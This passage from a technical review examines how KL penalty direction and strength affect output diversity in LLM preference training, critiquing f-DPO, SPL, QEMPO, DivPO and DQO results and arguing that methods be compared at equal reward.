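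The same paper also shows the problem with matching methods only on the coefficient. GPT-4o mini compared the two methods' answers to 32 prompts per dataset and preferred KLQ's overall at every coefficient tested. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ may generalise better because it handles the KL constraint in a more principled way. But policies with the same coefficient may have reached different KLs or rewards, and either difference could affect the judge's choice. Brown and colleagues had measured both, so they could have compared policies at equal KL instead. With so few prompts, the margins were also uncertain.

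In reasoning tasks, the evidence so far is about accuracy. *PrAg-PO* (2026) introduces a method that trains models on mathematics with varied prompt templates. The researchers also ran extended GRPO training with a larger KL coefficient of 0.04. The penalty delayed training collapse, but accuracy was much lower than with their method. They think the penalty kept the policy too close to the base model to explore. Their plot shows accuracy at each training step, but not the KL reached or the diversity of the solutions.

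None of these sweeps reports β, the KL reached, reward and diversity for the same set of runs. A repeat of the 2024 experiment could do so using the adaptive controller from Ziegler and colleagues, which adjusts β to reach a chosen KL. Training several seeds at targets of, say, 2, 5 and 10 nats would show how much diversity remains at each KL. Separate runs at fixed values of β, each with its own learning rate, would show whether a stronger penalty reduces diversity in PPO or whether the earlier result came from problems in the original training runs.

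## Forward KL against reverse KL at a single coefficient

Several papers attribute lost output diversity to the usual penalty, reverse KL, and recommend forward KL or a divergence between the two. But the best-known evidence compares these penalties at a single coefficient, and the same coefficient can result in very different optimisation strengths under different penalties.

### The two directions

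Reverse KL, the kind used so far, averages a log-ratio over the policy's own responses. Forward KL averages the opposite log-ratio over the reference model's responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-\log\pi(y)]$$

If the policy drops a response entirely, that response adds nothing to reverse KL but makes forward KL infinite. In the five-answer example, a policy that always answers A has a reverse KL of 0.69 nats and an infinite forward KL. This is why researchers call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering.

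Forward KL rules out a probability of zero but penalizes very small probabilities only lightly. Suppose the reference model gives a response 1% of the time, and training makes it a thousand times rarer. That adds only about 0.07 nats to forward KL, although users would almost never see the response.

The two labels also come from a different problem, fitting a policy to a fixed target. Lambert uses them in that sense when he describes SFT as minimising forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimising reverse KL to its optimal policy. He adds that the usual intuition can fail even there. Under reverse KL, a policy with several modes can move one towards the target and leave the others unchanged, whereas forward KL can take probability from old modes to cover the target.

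A KL penalty measures divergence from the reference model, so switching between forward and reverse KL changes the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common settings make the target too concentrated under either direction, and their remedy, MARA, works with both.

### Equal coefficients, then equal rewards

With a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

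where the constant $\lambda$, slightly above the highest reward, makes the probabilities add up to one. Low-reward responses lose probability much more slowly than under the exponential formula for reverse KL. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses this formula to show that a forward KL penalty still allows collapse. If the best strategy beats every other by at least $\Delta$ in reward, the others together keep at most $\beta/\Delta$ times their original probability. Suppose the best strategy starts at 50%, $\Delta$ is 0.1 and β is 0.01. The others then keep at most 5% of the total. Under reverse KL, if they all trail by exactly 0.1, they keep about 0.005%.

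So forward KL does preserve more at equal β, but it also leaves more probability on worse responses. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out both optima for a pass-or-fail reward. If the reference model passes with probability $q$, the optimal policies pass with probability

$$Z_{\mathrm{forward}}=\frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta q}}{2},\qquad Z_{\mathrm{reverse}}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac1\beta\right)$$

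Forward KL and reverse KL both keep the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong answers. So if β is set separately for each penalty to give equal pass rates, the two policies are identical.

With graded rewards, the policies differ even at equal reward. The table shows the optimal policies under both penalties for the two earlier examples.

| Example | Penalty | β | Mean reward | Entropy (nats) |
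|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five answers, pass or fail | Reverse KL | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.87 |
| Five answers, pass or fail | Forward KL | 0.1 | 0.977 | 0.97 |
| Five answers, pass or fail | Reverse KL | 0.38 | 0.977 | 0.97 |
| Four responses, rewards 0 to 3 | Reverse KL | 0.34 | 2.94 | 0.22 |
| Four responses, rewards 0 to 3 | Forward KL | 0.34 | 2.76 | 0.56 |
| Four responses, rewards 0 to 3 | Reverse KL | 0.62 | 2.76 | 0.61 |

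In the first example, all of forward KL's extra entropy at equal β comes from giving wrong answers more often. In the second, forward KL has more than twice the entropy of reverse KL at equal β, but slightly less at equal reward. It cannot have more at equal reward because the reference model is uniform, so the exponential tilt that reverse KL produces has the highest entropy of any policy with the same mean reward.

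Other reference models can reverse that result. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and a mean reward of 1.21, forward KL leaves 0.76 nats of entropy and reverse KL leaves 0.69. Theory therefore doesn't determine which direction is better at equal reward for a real language model with graded rewards.

### How f-DPO changes the loss

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended DPO to a family of penalties called f-divergences. The ratio $u=\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model. An f-divergence is the average of $f(u)$ over the reference model's responses, for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Reverse KL uses $f(u)=u\log u$, and forward KL uses $f(u)=-\log u$. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their average, and the α-divergences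 run from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

DPO needs a formula for the reward implied by a policy. Under an f-divergence penalty, it is $\beta f'(u)$ plus a constant for the prompt, where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. The difficulty is that probabilities can't be negative, and enforcing this could add a separate unknown term for each response. Wang and colleagues prove that these terms vanish when $f'$ is invertible and undefined at zero, because the optimal policy then gives every response some probability. The constant cancels as in ordinary DPO, leaving the loss

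$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w)-\beta f'(u_l)\big)\right]$$

for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. This covers all the penalties above, and reverse KL gives back ordinary DPO. Total variation and chi-squared divergence fail the condition.

### What the HH table measures

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on Anthropic HH, a dataset of paired responses labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They sampled 25 responses per test prompt to measure diversity. These are their results at temperature 1. Distinct-2 is the original distinct score for two-token sequences.

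| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

They read this as a trade-off between alignment and diversity that users can adjust by choosing a divergence. They don't define accuracy, but it is almost certainly pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implied reward. The DPO code they adapted logs this figure during evaluation. The six accuracies also correspond exactly to 172, 171, 153, 158, 147 and 139 correct out of 256, which suggests a test on 256 pairs.

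If so, the accuracy column is based on the probabilities that the policy gives to responses already in the dataset, while the diversity columns are based on newly sampled text. Accuracy therefore doesn't directly measure the sampled responses, and a policy can rank the dataset's pairs well but still write poor responses.

Chance is 50% on this test, and with 256 pairs the standard error is about 3 points. The forward KL policy has the highest entropy but is only 11 pairs above chance, so it may have learned very little from the preferences. The table has no row for the model before preference training. If that model also has an entropy of about 13, the forward KL policy is close to an untrained copy, which would rank first in any comparison based on diversity alone.

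Changing the temperature could also produce differences of this size. Raising it from 1 to 1.4 increased the reverse KL model's distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.657. A much smaller increase in temperature would probably have been enough to reach forward KL's 0.210, though it might have lowered quality somewhat.

In a separate test, GPT-4 compared the models' generated answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and most comparisons ended in ties. JS won 15% of its comparisons with reverse KL and lost 7.5%. It won 19% against α = 0.5 and lost 7%, while α = 0.5 won 8.8% against forward KL and lost 4.4%. This is some evidence that, except for JS, the more diverse models in the HH table wrote worse answers.

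*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models with Human Preferences* (Wang, 2025) recommends JS as the first choice, citing its diversity and GPT-4's preference for it. The preference is the better reason, because JS's distinct-2 score is only 0.008 higher than reverse KL's at temperature 1 and slightly lower at temperature 1.4 (0.644 against 0.657).

### One β, six strengths

The paper gives β = 0.1 for its film review experiment but doesn't state the value used for the HH table. It was probably also 0.1, since the HH training followed the configuration of Rafailov and colleagues.

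Suppose people prefer one response to another 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their rewards differ by $\log 4$, or 1.39, so at β = 0.1 the difference $f'(u_w)-f'(u_l)$ has to be 13.9. If the preferred response keeps its original probability, the loss is lowest on such pairs when the rejected response has become this much rarer:

| Penalty | $f'(u)$, up to a constant | How much rarer the rejected response becomes |
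|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\log u$ | 1,000,000 times |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | 2,100,000 times |
| α = 0.3 | $-u^{-0.3}/0.3$ | 240 times |
| α = 0.5 | $-u^{-0.5}/0.5$ | 63 times |
| α = 0.7 | $-u^{-0.7}/0.7$ | 30 times |
| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | 15 times |

Under forward KL, a small change in the policy can satisfy the loss, while under reverse KL the loss keeps driving changes in the policy long after that. Real runs stop well before a millionfold change, so these numbers don't predict where each run ended, but they show the same pattern as the HH results. In both, reverse KL and JS are close together, there is a large gap between them and α = 0.3, and the rest follow in order of entropy.

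Calibration results from the same setup also suggest that forward KL changed the model least. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, here in picking the preferred response of a pair. Wang and colleagues plotted it during training at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The plot for reverse KL covers errors from about 0.34 to 0.38, and the plot for forward KL covers about 0.334 to 0.338. They treat the smaller rise under forward KL as a benefit, which it is for calibration, but a model that has barely trained would also show a small rise.

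The problem is worse in PPO, where the penalty is part of each token's reward. When the policy makes a token much less likely than the reference model does, the forward KL penalty grows far faster than the reverse one. In training plots, per-token reverse KL stays below about 0.5, while forward KL reaches the thousands. This made PPO unstable, so Wang and colleagues added a version that applies the penalty separately from the reward.

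### What the film-review curves support

The film-review experiment is much closer to a fair comparison. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive reviews and scored its output with a sentiment classifier, so the reward does apply to generated text. They plotted reward against divergence for f-DPO and both versions of PPO, using four PPO coefficients from 0.01 to 0.3. For each penalty they tried, f-DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at the same divergence. This is good evidence that f-DPO is more efficient on this task, especially since PPO trained directly on the classifier's score.

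These plots can't be used to rank the penalties, because each plot's horizontal axis measures the KL direction used as the penalty. Five nats of reverse KL isn't the same amount of drift as five nats of forward KL. Computing reverse KL for every policy, whichever penalty it was trained with, would have put them all on one axis.

Another plot shows reward against entropy. Entropy rises from 3.66 for reverse KL to 3.75 for JS and 4.12 for forward KL, with the α-divergences between JS and forward KL. The plot has only one point per penalty, all at β = 0.1, although the paper calls it a trade-off curve. Reverse KL at larger β would also give higher entropy and lower reward, and its curve might pass above or below the other five points.

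### The 2025 re-test

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) also tested f-DPO, as a baseline for their own method, which the next section covers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the HH data with α at 0, 0.001, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. They stopped at 1 because larger values produced incoherent text.

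Their evaluation fixes the main weakness of the original table. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 held-out prompts, scored them with a separately trained reward model, and measured diversity on samples for the same kind of prompt. They also sampled ordinary DPO at temperatures from 1 to 1.5, so α and temperature can be compared as ways to trade reward for diversity.

But every run used β = 0.1, so raising α could again both change the divergence and weaken the training. The re-test can show whether changing α is a useful way to get more diversity at a given reward, but not whether reverse KL with a larger β would do just as well. Slocum and colleagues also report the f-DPO results only in plots, without giving scores or stating a conclusion, so the re-test does little to strengthen or weaken the original claim.

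### Later work on verifiable rewards

Researchers have since returned to the question in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where accuracy and pass@k replace reward and diversity. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame reverse KL for narrowing the policy and propose a method called DPH-RL. Before training, the model answers every prompt eight times. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, prompts with at least six correct answers go into a "near-perfect" set. DPH-RL trains on the other prompts with no penalty. On the near-perfect set, it drops the reward and uses only forward KL or JS divergence to keep the policy close to the initial model.

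This model was trained on the Bird benchmark to write database queries, then tested on Bird and a related benchmark, Spider. Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always chooses the most likely token.

| Policy | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
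| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| DPH-RL, JS on all prompts | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL happen to have almost equal greedy accuracy, and their pass@16 is almost equal too, so forward KL has no visible advantage there. Their rewards are only approximately matched, because greedy accuracy is a stand-in for the average reward of sampled answers. JS beats reverse KL on both Bird scores, but Li and colleagues tried several coefficients and thresholds for JS and reported the best version as their main result. They also swept the reverse KL coefficient and chose 0.01 because values above 0.02 held back learning.

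On Spider, forward KL leads by 6.4 points in greedy accuracy and 5.1 in pass@16, so weaker training can't explain its lead. The same is true on maths problems, where the forward KL model averaged 61.0% and the reverse KL model 48.5% after training on database queries. Neither model trained on Spider or maths, so these results mainly reflect forgetting. Before training, the model's greedy accuracy on Spider already matched the reverse KL model's, and its pass@16 was far higher.

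However, the benefit may not come from the direction of KL, because DPH-RL also changes which prompts carry a penalty and keeps rehearsing answers from the initial model. A fair test of direction would apply reverse KL to the same near-perfect prompts and no penalty to the rest. When Li and colleagues applied JS to all prompts, greedy accuracy on Bird fell by 5.4 points and pass@16 rose by 4.2, which is at least partly the usual trade-off between accuracy and diversity.

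*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the opposite ranking with a different algorithm. Reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematics on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the paper suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. The HH table also shows more entropy with less accuracy.

*ARMOR* (2026) tracked both forward and reverse KL during training with a reverse KL penalty. Forward KL rose a lot as the policy dropped some of the reference model's reasoning paths, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also suppressed useful exploration. Forward KL can therefore be a good diagnostic even for a team that doesn't train with it.

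*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to a comparison at equal reward. It proposes CoKL, which applies forward KL only to the relative probabilities of correct answers. In an artificial task with several correct actions per input, the researchers swept the coefficient for each penalty and compared the runs closest to 96% correct. CoKL covered more of the correct actions than forward KL, reverse KL, JS or an entropy bonus.

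The comparison is well designed, but the optimal policies can't explain CoKL's lead. The paper's theorems show that forward KL, reverse KL and CoKL all leave the relative probabilities of correct actions unchanged at their optima. The lead must come from the training process or from the use of one small network for all inputs. Forward and reverse KL could differ in practice for the same reasons.

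The same paper trained Qwen models on mathematics and then on general chat. Forward KL kept more mathematical ability than reverse KL at all three model sizes and had the higher chat reward at two of them. Like the database experiment, this supports forward KL as protection against forgetting, but it doesn't measure how varied the answers to one prompt are.

Forward KL has a fairly well-supported advantage in retaining old skills, at least when it involves rehearsing the initial model's answers. No study here shows that forward KL gives more diverse outputs than reverse KL at equal reward with everything else the same, and the one comparison that nearly meets those conditions, on Bird, is a tie.

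### The missing HH experiment

A first check needs only one reverse KL training run with saved checkpoints. Early in the run, pairwise accuracy should pass through 54% and then 62%, the values for forward KL and α = 0.5. If entropy at those checkpoints is close to 13.01 and 12.90, shorter training with reverse KL explains the diversity in the HH table. Using the full HH test set of about 8,500 pairs would reduce the standard error of accuracy from 3 points to about 0.5.

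Settling the question at equal reward requires sweeping β for each penalty. All runs should start from the same Pythia 2.8B model after SFT. The ranges have to differ because a β of about 0.5 under reverse KL corresponds to the same fifteenfold change as a β of 0.1 under forward KL. Reverse KL could run from 0.05 to 2, JS over a similar range, and forward KL from 0.1 down to 0.001 or lower. Five values of β and three seeds for each of the three penalties make 45 runs.

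Each policy would then write 16 responses to each of the same 500 prompts at temperature 1. A reward model trained on separate comparisons would score the responses, and the researchers would measure their per-input diversity and each policy's reverse KL from the SFT model. The plot should also include the SFT model and the reverse KL policy at several temperatures.

If the reverse KL curve passes through the forward KL points, the HH table shows a difference in training strength. If forward KL or JS stays above the reverse KL curve at equal reward, by more than the spread between seeds, the choice of divergence matters. The curves could also cross, with forward KL ahead only at low rewards. A team that needs a highly optimised model would then have little reason to switch from reverse KL.

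## Methods designed to preserve diversity, compared at equal reward

Raising the sampling temperature makes a trained model's outputs more varied without further training. Training the model less hard also increases variety. A method designed to preserve diversity is worth the extra work only if it gives more variety than these two simple remedies at the same reward. Only one of the five methods below was compared with a baseline that used both.

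### A temperature for whole responses

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues proposed, changes one weight in the RLHF objective. The KL penalty equals cross-entropy minus entropy, so a single β does two jobs: it pulls the policy towards text that the reference model finds likely, and it pays the policy for variety. SPL gives each job its own weight:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{CE}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

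(This α is unrelated to the α-divergences of the previous section.) Setting α equal to β gives back the usual objective. The optimum is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}=\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}$$

The bracket is the usual optimum before rescaling. SPL therefore aims at the usual optimum sampled at a whole-response temperature of α/β, which Slocum and colleagues call the global temperature. Their experiments use a DPO-style loss with the same optimum:

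$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

SPL was designed partly to represent opinions fairly. As the previous section showed, an 80% preference at β = 0.1 makes the less popular answer a million times rarer. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, SPL with α = 1 would still produce the less popular one 20% of the time. In practice, SPL worked best between these extremes. Slocum and colleagues suggest label noise as one reason. Raters disagree on 37% of the HH preference pairs, probably often by accident, and a model that reproduces every disagreement includes those mistakes.

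In theory, SPL preserves more diversity than weaker training at equal reward. Among all policies with a given mean reward, the usual objective picks the one with the largest H − CE, and SPL picks the one with the largest τH − CE, where τ = α/β. Each choice gives an inequality between the two policies, and adding them gives $(\tau-1)(H_{\mathrm{SPL}}-H_{\mathrm{usual}})\ge 0$. So for τ above 1, SPL's optimum has at least as much entropy. Its KL is also at least as high, because the usual optimum has the lowest KL of any policy with its reward. In the five-answer example, SPL with β = 0.1 and τ = 2 has a reward of 0.997, an entropy of 1.06 nats and a KL of 0.33. The usual objective reaches the same reward at β = 0.22, with an entropy of 0.89 and a KL of 0.27.

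If each of the five answers is a single token, SPL has no advantage over raising the temperature, because sampling the usual β = 0.1 policy at temperature 2 gives exactly the SPL policy with no retraining. Any advantage has to come from longer text, where errors from token-by-token sampling accumulate. If a raised temperature gives each token a 1% chance of being nonsense, 87% of 200-token responses will contain at least one nonsense token.

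### The nine plots and the maths test

Slocum and colleagues used the same Mistral model and HH data as in their re-test of f-DPO, and trained SPL at global temperatures from 1 to 11. To increase the DPO model's diversity, they tried several sampling methods, including plain temperature up to 1.5 and higher temperatures combined with min-p, top-p or top-k truncation. For most of these, they stopped where responses became nonsensical.

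Nine plots compare SPL with DPO, each pairing one of three quality scores with one of three diversity scores. SPL beat DPO with plain temperature sampling on all nine, and it beat every sampling method on six. On the other three, at least one form of truncation matched it.

The most informative of the nine plots are the three that measure reward and diversity on the same kind of prompt. Their diversity scores are embedding distance and a GPT-4o mini judge's ratings of logical disagreement and of varied content. Three others measure quality by win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of mostly technical questions, but measure diversity on HH prompts. The last three use cross-entropy with the reference model as the quality score, which measures how ordinary a response is more than how good it is.

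The quality of SPL's responses fell at high global temperatures, but they never became mostly nonsensical, even at 11. DPO at temperature 1.4 and SPL at a global temperature of 2 expressed a similar spread of views across 32 responses to each of 60 political statements. The printed DPO samples contain stray code and broken words, while the SPL samples mostly read as English. This comparison of coherence rests on examples rather than a score.

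These runs also kept β at 0.1, so the plots have no curve for DPO with a larger β. The entropy argument above implies that SPL would still be more diverse than DPO at equal reward, but the argument applies to fully optimised policies, and nobody has checked whether the result holds for embedding distance or judged diversity.

The maths test used a different Mistral model and sampled 128 answers per problem. Slocum and colleagues call the score best-of-128, but it is the same as pass@128.

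| Problems | DPO, temp. 1 | DPO, temp. 1.1 | SPL, global 1.1 | SPL, global 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, easy | 92.8% | 94.5% | 92.6% | 86.1% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

SPL leads only on the hard problems, and raising DPO's sampling temperature from its default to 1.1 removes about half of SPL's ten-point lead on GSM8K. Two pairs of policies happen to have equal reward, measured as single-sample accuracy. On hard GSM8K problems, DPO and SPL both score 1.24% at temperature 1.1, and SPL leads by 4.3 points with 128 samples. On hard MATH problems, DPO at 1.1 and SPL at 1.2 both score 0.85%, and SPL's lead with 128 samples is 1.3 points.

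Those leads are small for a test of this size. Each benchmark contributed 200 problems, so even if all were in the hard group, each GSM8K figure would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. When both methods also used min-p, DPO was ahead on hard GSM8K problems and SPL on hard MATH problems. The maths test therefore gives little reason to retrain a model with SPL if min-p is available.

### Entropy maximisation under a quality constraint

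Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, start from what is in effect a matched-reward comparison. They ask for the policy with the most entropy among all those whose mean reward is at least that of the RLHF optimum. The answer, QEMPO, is proportional to $e^{\lambda r(y)}$ and has no reference model in it. A second version, QEMPO-KL, also limits the KL divergence, and its optimum is

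$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_2+1}}\,e^{\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2+1}r(y)}$$

This is SPL's optimum with $\alpha=(1+\lambda_2)/\lambda_1$ and $\beta=\lambda_2/\lambda_1$. The same substitution turns QEMPO-KL's loss for preference pairs into exactly SPL's loss. On preference pairs, the two methods can therefore differ only in their settings, although Pan and colleagues derive their objective differently and describe it as distinct from SPL's. Plain QEMPO is the case β = 0. QEMPO-KL's main setting is SPL with α = 0.014 and β = 0.01, which gives a global temperature of 1.4.

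They trained four models on a general preference dataset and measured quality with GPT-4o's scores on MT-Bench. Diversity is an average of lexical, semantic and syntactic scores. Each cell gives diversity, then quality:

| Starting model | Untrained | Baseline | SPL | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3, 6.00 | 40.4, 6.30 | 42.7, 6.29 | 42.9, 6.54 | 42.5, 6.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3, 5.32 | 41.8, 5.68 | 43.6, 5.15 | 43.8, 5.82 | 44.1, 5.55 |
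| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3, 7.78 | 37.0, 7.90 | 40.8, 7.82 | 38.7, 7.92 | 38.3, 7.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5, 7.67 | 38.0, 7.80 | 37.2, 6.71 | 39.2, 7.84 | 39.7, 7.31 |

The baseline, labelled RLHF, follows a published DPO recipe with β = 0.01. SPL looks erratic, with the lowest diversity and quality of any method on Llama-3.1-8B. Pan and colleagues blame its separate treatment of entropy and cross-entropy, but QEMPO-KL separates them in the same way. The gap between SPL and QEMPO-KL can only come from different values of α and β or from noise in training. The paper lists settings for the baseline and for its own methods but not for SPL. This shows the problem with comparing single checkpoints, since the same loss appears in the table under two names and looks like two methods of different quality.

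QEMPO scores higher than the baseline on both quality and diversity for all four models, so weaker training can't explain its diversity. On the two larger models, the quality scores are almost equal, and QEMPO leads on diversity by 1.8 and 1.2 points. Quality is matched more closely in a small sweep on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where QEMPO with 1/λ = 0.01 has a diversity of 43.6 at a quality of 6.31, against 40.4 at 6.30 for the baseline. But the baseline has only one setting and one sampling temperature, and the differences are small enough that raising its temperature slightly might eliminate them.

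The guarantee of higher entropy at equal reward doesn't carry over to these runs, because training fixes λ in advance instead of adjusting it to meet the reward target. Plain QEMPO's objective also has no penalty to keep the policy's text sensible. The runs on preference pairs were short and used low learning rates, so the policy probably stayed close to the starting model even without one. When Pan and colleagues moved to reinforcement learning on maths problems, entropy rose too far and reward fell sharply. They fixed this by applying the entropy-raising term only to correct answers. QEMPO and the baseline then had similar pass@1, and QEMPO pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew, especially on harder problems. This is close to a comparison at equal reward, though it again lacks a temperature sweep.

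### Choosing different training pairs

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes how preference pairs are chosen. The model generates a pool of responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. With such a pool, ordinary DPO pairs the best response with the worst. DivPO instead prefers the most unusual response within a band below the top score and rejects the most typical one within a band above the bottom score. Each band's width, ρ, is a percentage of the score range. At ρ = 0 the method is ordinary DPO, and at 50% the two bands cover the whole pool.

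*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly on a writing task in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists five words for a story with a given title. The table covers 16 responses per title, so at most 80 different words. "Unusual" here means improbable under the model.

| Policy | Different words | Mean reward | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
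| Untrained | 47.8 | 0.1178 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.1759 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 0.1752 | 87.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 0.1716 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 0.1645 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.1645 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.1446 | 39.7% |

In the headline result, DivPO with ρ = 30% produces 75% more different words than DPO at a 6% lower reward. The two policies aren't matched on reward, and DivPO's win rate is 16 points lower. Interpolating DivPO's curve at DPO's win rate of 83.5% gives about 35 different words, 13% more than DPO. At DPO's mean reward, DivPO has no lead, because the closest DivPO run has both a slightly lower reward and fewer different words.

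The two quality scores disagree partly because any response without exactly five words gets a reward of zero, so mean reward depends on both how good the words are and how often the model follows the instruction. At ρ = 50%, DivPO has a clearly higher mean reward than the untrained model but loses most comparisons against it, which suggests that much of its gain comes from giving exactly five words more often.

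Lanchantin and colleagues compared DivPO with a fuller baseline curve than most studies do, training DPO at several values of β. They report that DivPO had equal or higher diversity at every level of quality, though their own figures for ρ = 1% show an exception near the top of the quality range. They varied temperature only for the untrained model, not for the DPO model. This is a serious gap on this task because the responses are five words long, so raising the token-level temperature has little room to reduce quality. DPO at temperature 1.3 might match or exceed DivPO's diversity at equal quality.

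As a check, untrained Llama turned each policy's keywords into one-paragraph stories, again 16 per title. Stories from the DPO keywords and from the DivPO keywords at ρ = 1% had the same reward (0.1638) and almost the same number of different words, 708 for DPO and 709 for DivPO. Stories from the untrained model's keywords had 766 different words, and interpolating DivPO's curve at the same reward gives 771. On this measure, DivPO moved along the existing trade-off between reward and diversity without improving it.

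A third task gives stronger support. The model had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and job in a fixed format, and it was rewarded only for following the format. For 10,000 samples of a single prompt, diversity is the number of different values in a field divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three fields.

| Policy | Diversity | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.1% | 45.5% |
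| DPO, trained on fresh samples | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO, trained on fresh samples | 54.1% | 99.8% |

These are single checkpoints, but the two trained policies have almost the same reward, and DivPO's diversity is more than twice that of the untrained model. An earlier DPO checkpoint would be very unlikely to match that diversity, since it would be closer to the untrained model's 24%. Lanchantin and colleagues found that raising the untrained model's temperature quickly made its outputs worse. They didn't try this with the DPO model, which follows the format far more reliably and might work at a higher temperature.

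### Rewarding the spread of a group

*Enhancing Diversity in Large Language Models via Determinantal Point Processes* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) adds a diversity bonus to reinforcement learning. The method, DQO, samples k responses to a prompt and turns each into an embedding vector of length one. It then computes the determinant of their similarity matrix $L$, which equals the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two responses with cosine similarity c, the determinant is $1-c^2$. With more responses, it is zero if any two embeddings are identical, so a policy can't get a high bonus by alternating between two very different stock answers, as it could if the bonus used average pairwise distance.

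A determinant of zero has an infinitely negative logarithm, so the working version adds the identity matrix $I$ and gives each response the bonus

$$\log\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)}$$

where $L_{-i}$ leaves out response i. With four responses, the bonus is 0.69 for each if they are all unrelated and 0.22 if they are all identical. With two, the range is only 0.41 to 0.69, which may be why DQO with k = 2 barely changed diversity in one of the tests.

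Chen and colleagues compared DQO with the same training on reward alone, using models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They plotted quality against diversity twice, once across training steps and once across sampling temperatures, with a curve for each method. DQO was ahead throughout on both plots. This design answers the two cheap explanations, an undertrained policy and a baseline sampled too cautiously. The plots come without exact figures, but the sweeps of the bonus weight and of k include two almost exact matches on quality:

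| Task | Policy | Quality, one response | Quality, best of ten | Distinct four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K maths | GRPO | 73.6% | 87.9% | 0.32 |
| GSM8K maths | DQO, weight 2, k = 4 | 73.7% | 92.7% | 0.54 |
| Dolly instructions | PPO | 5.65 | 8.39 | 0.64 |
| Dolly instructions | DQO, weight 1, k = 8 | 5.64 | 8.64 | 0.79 |

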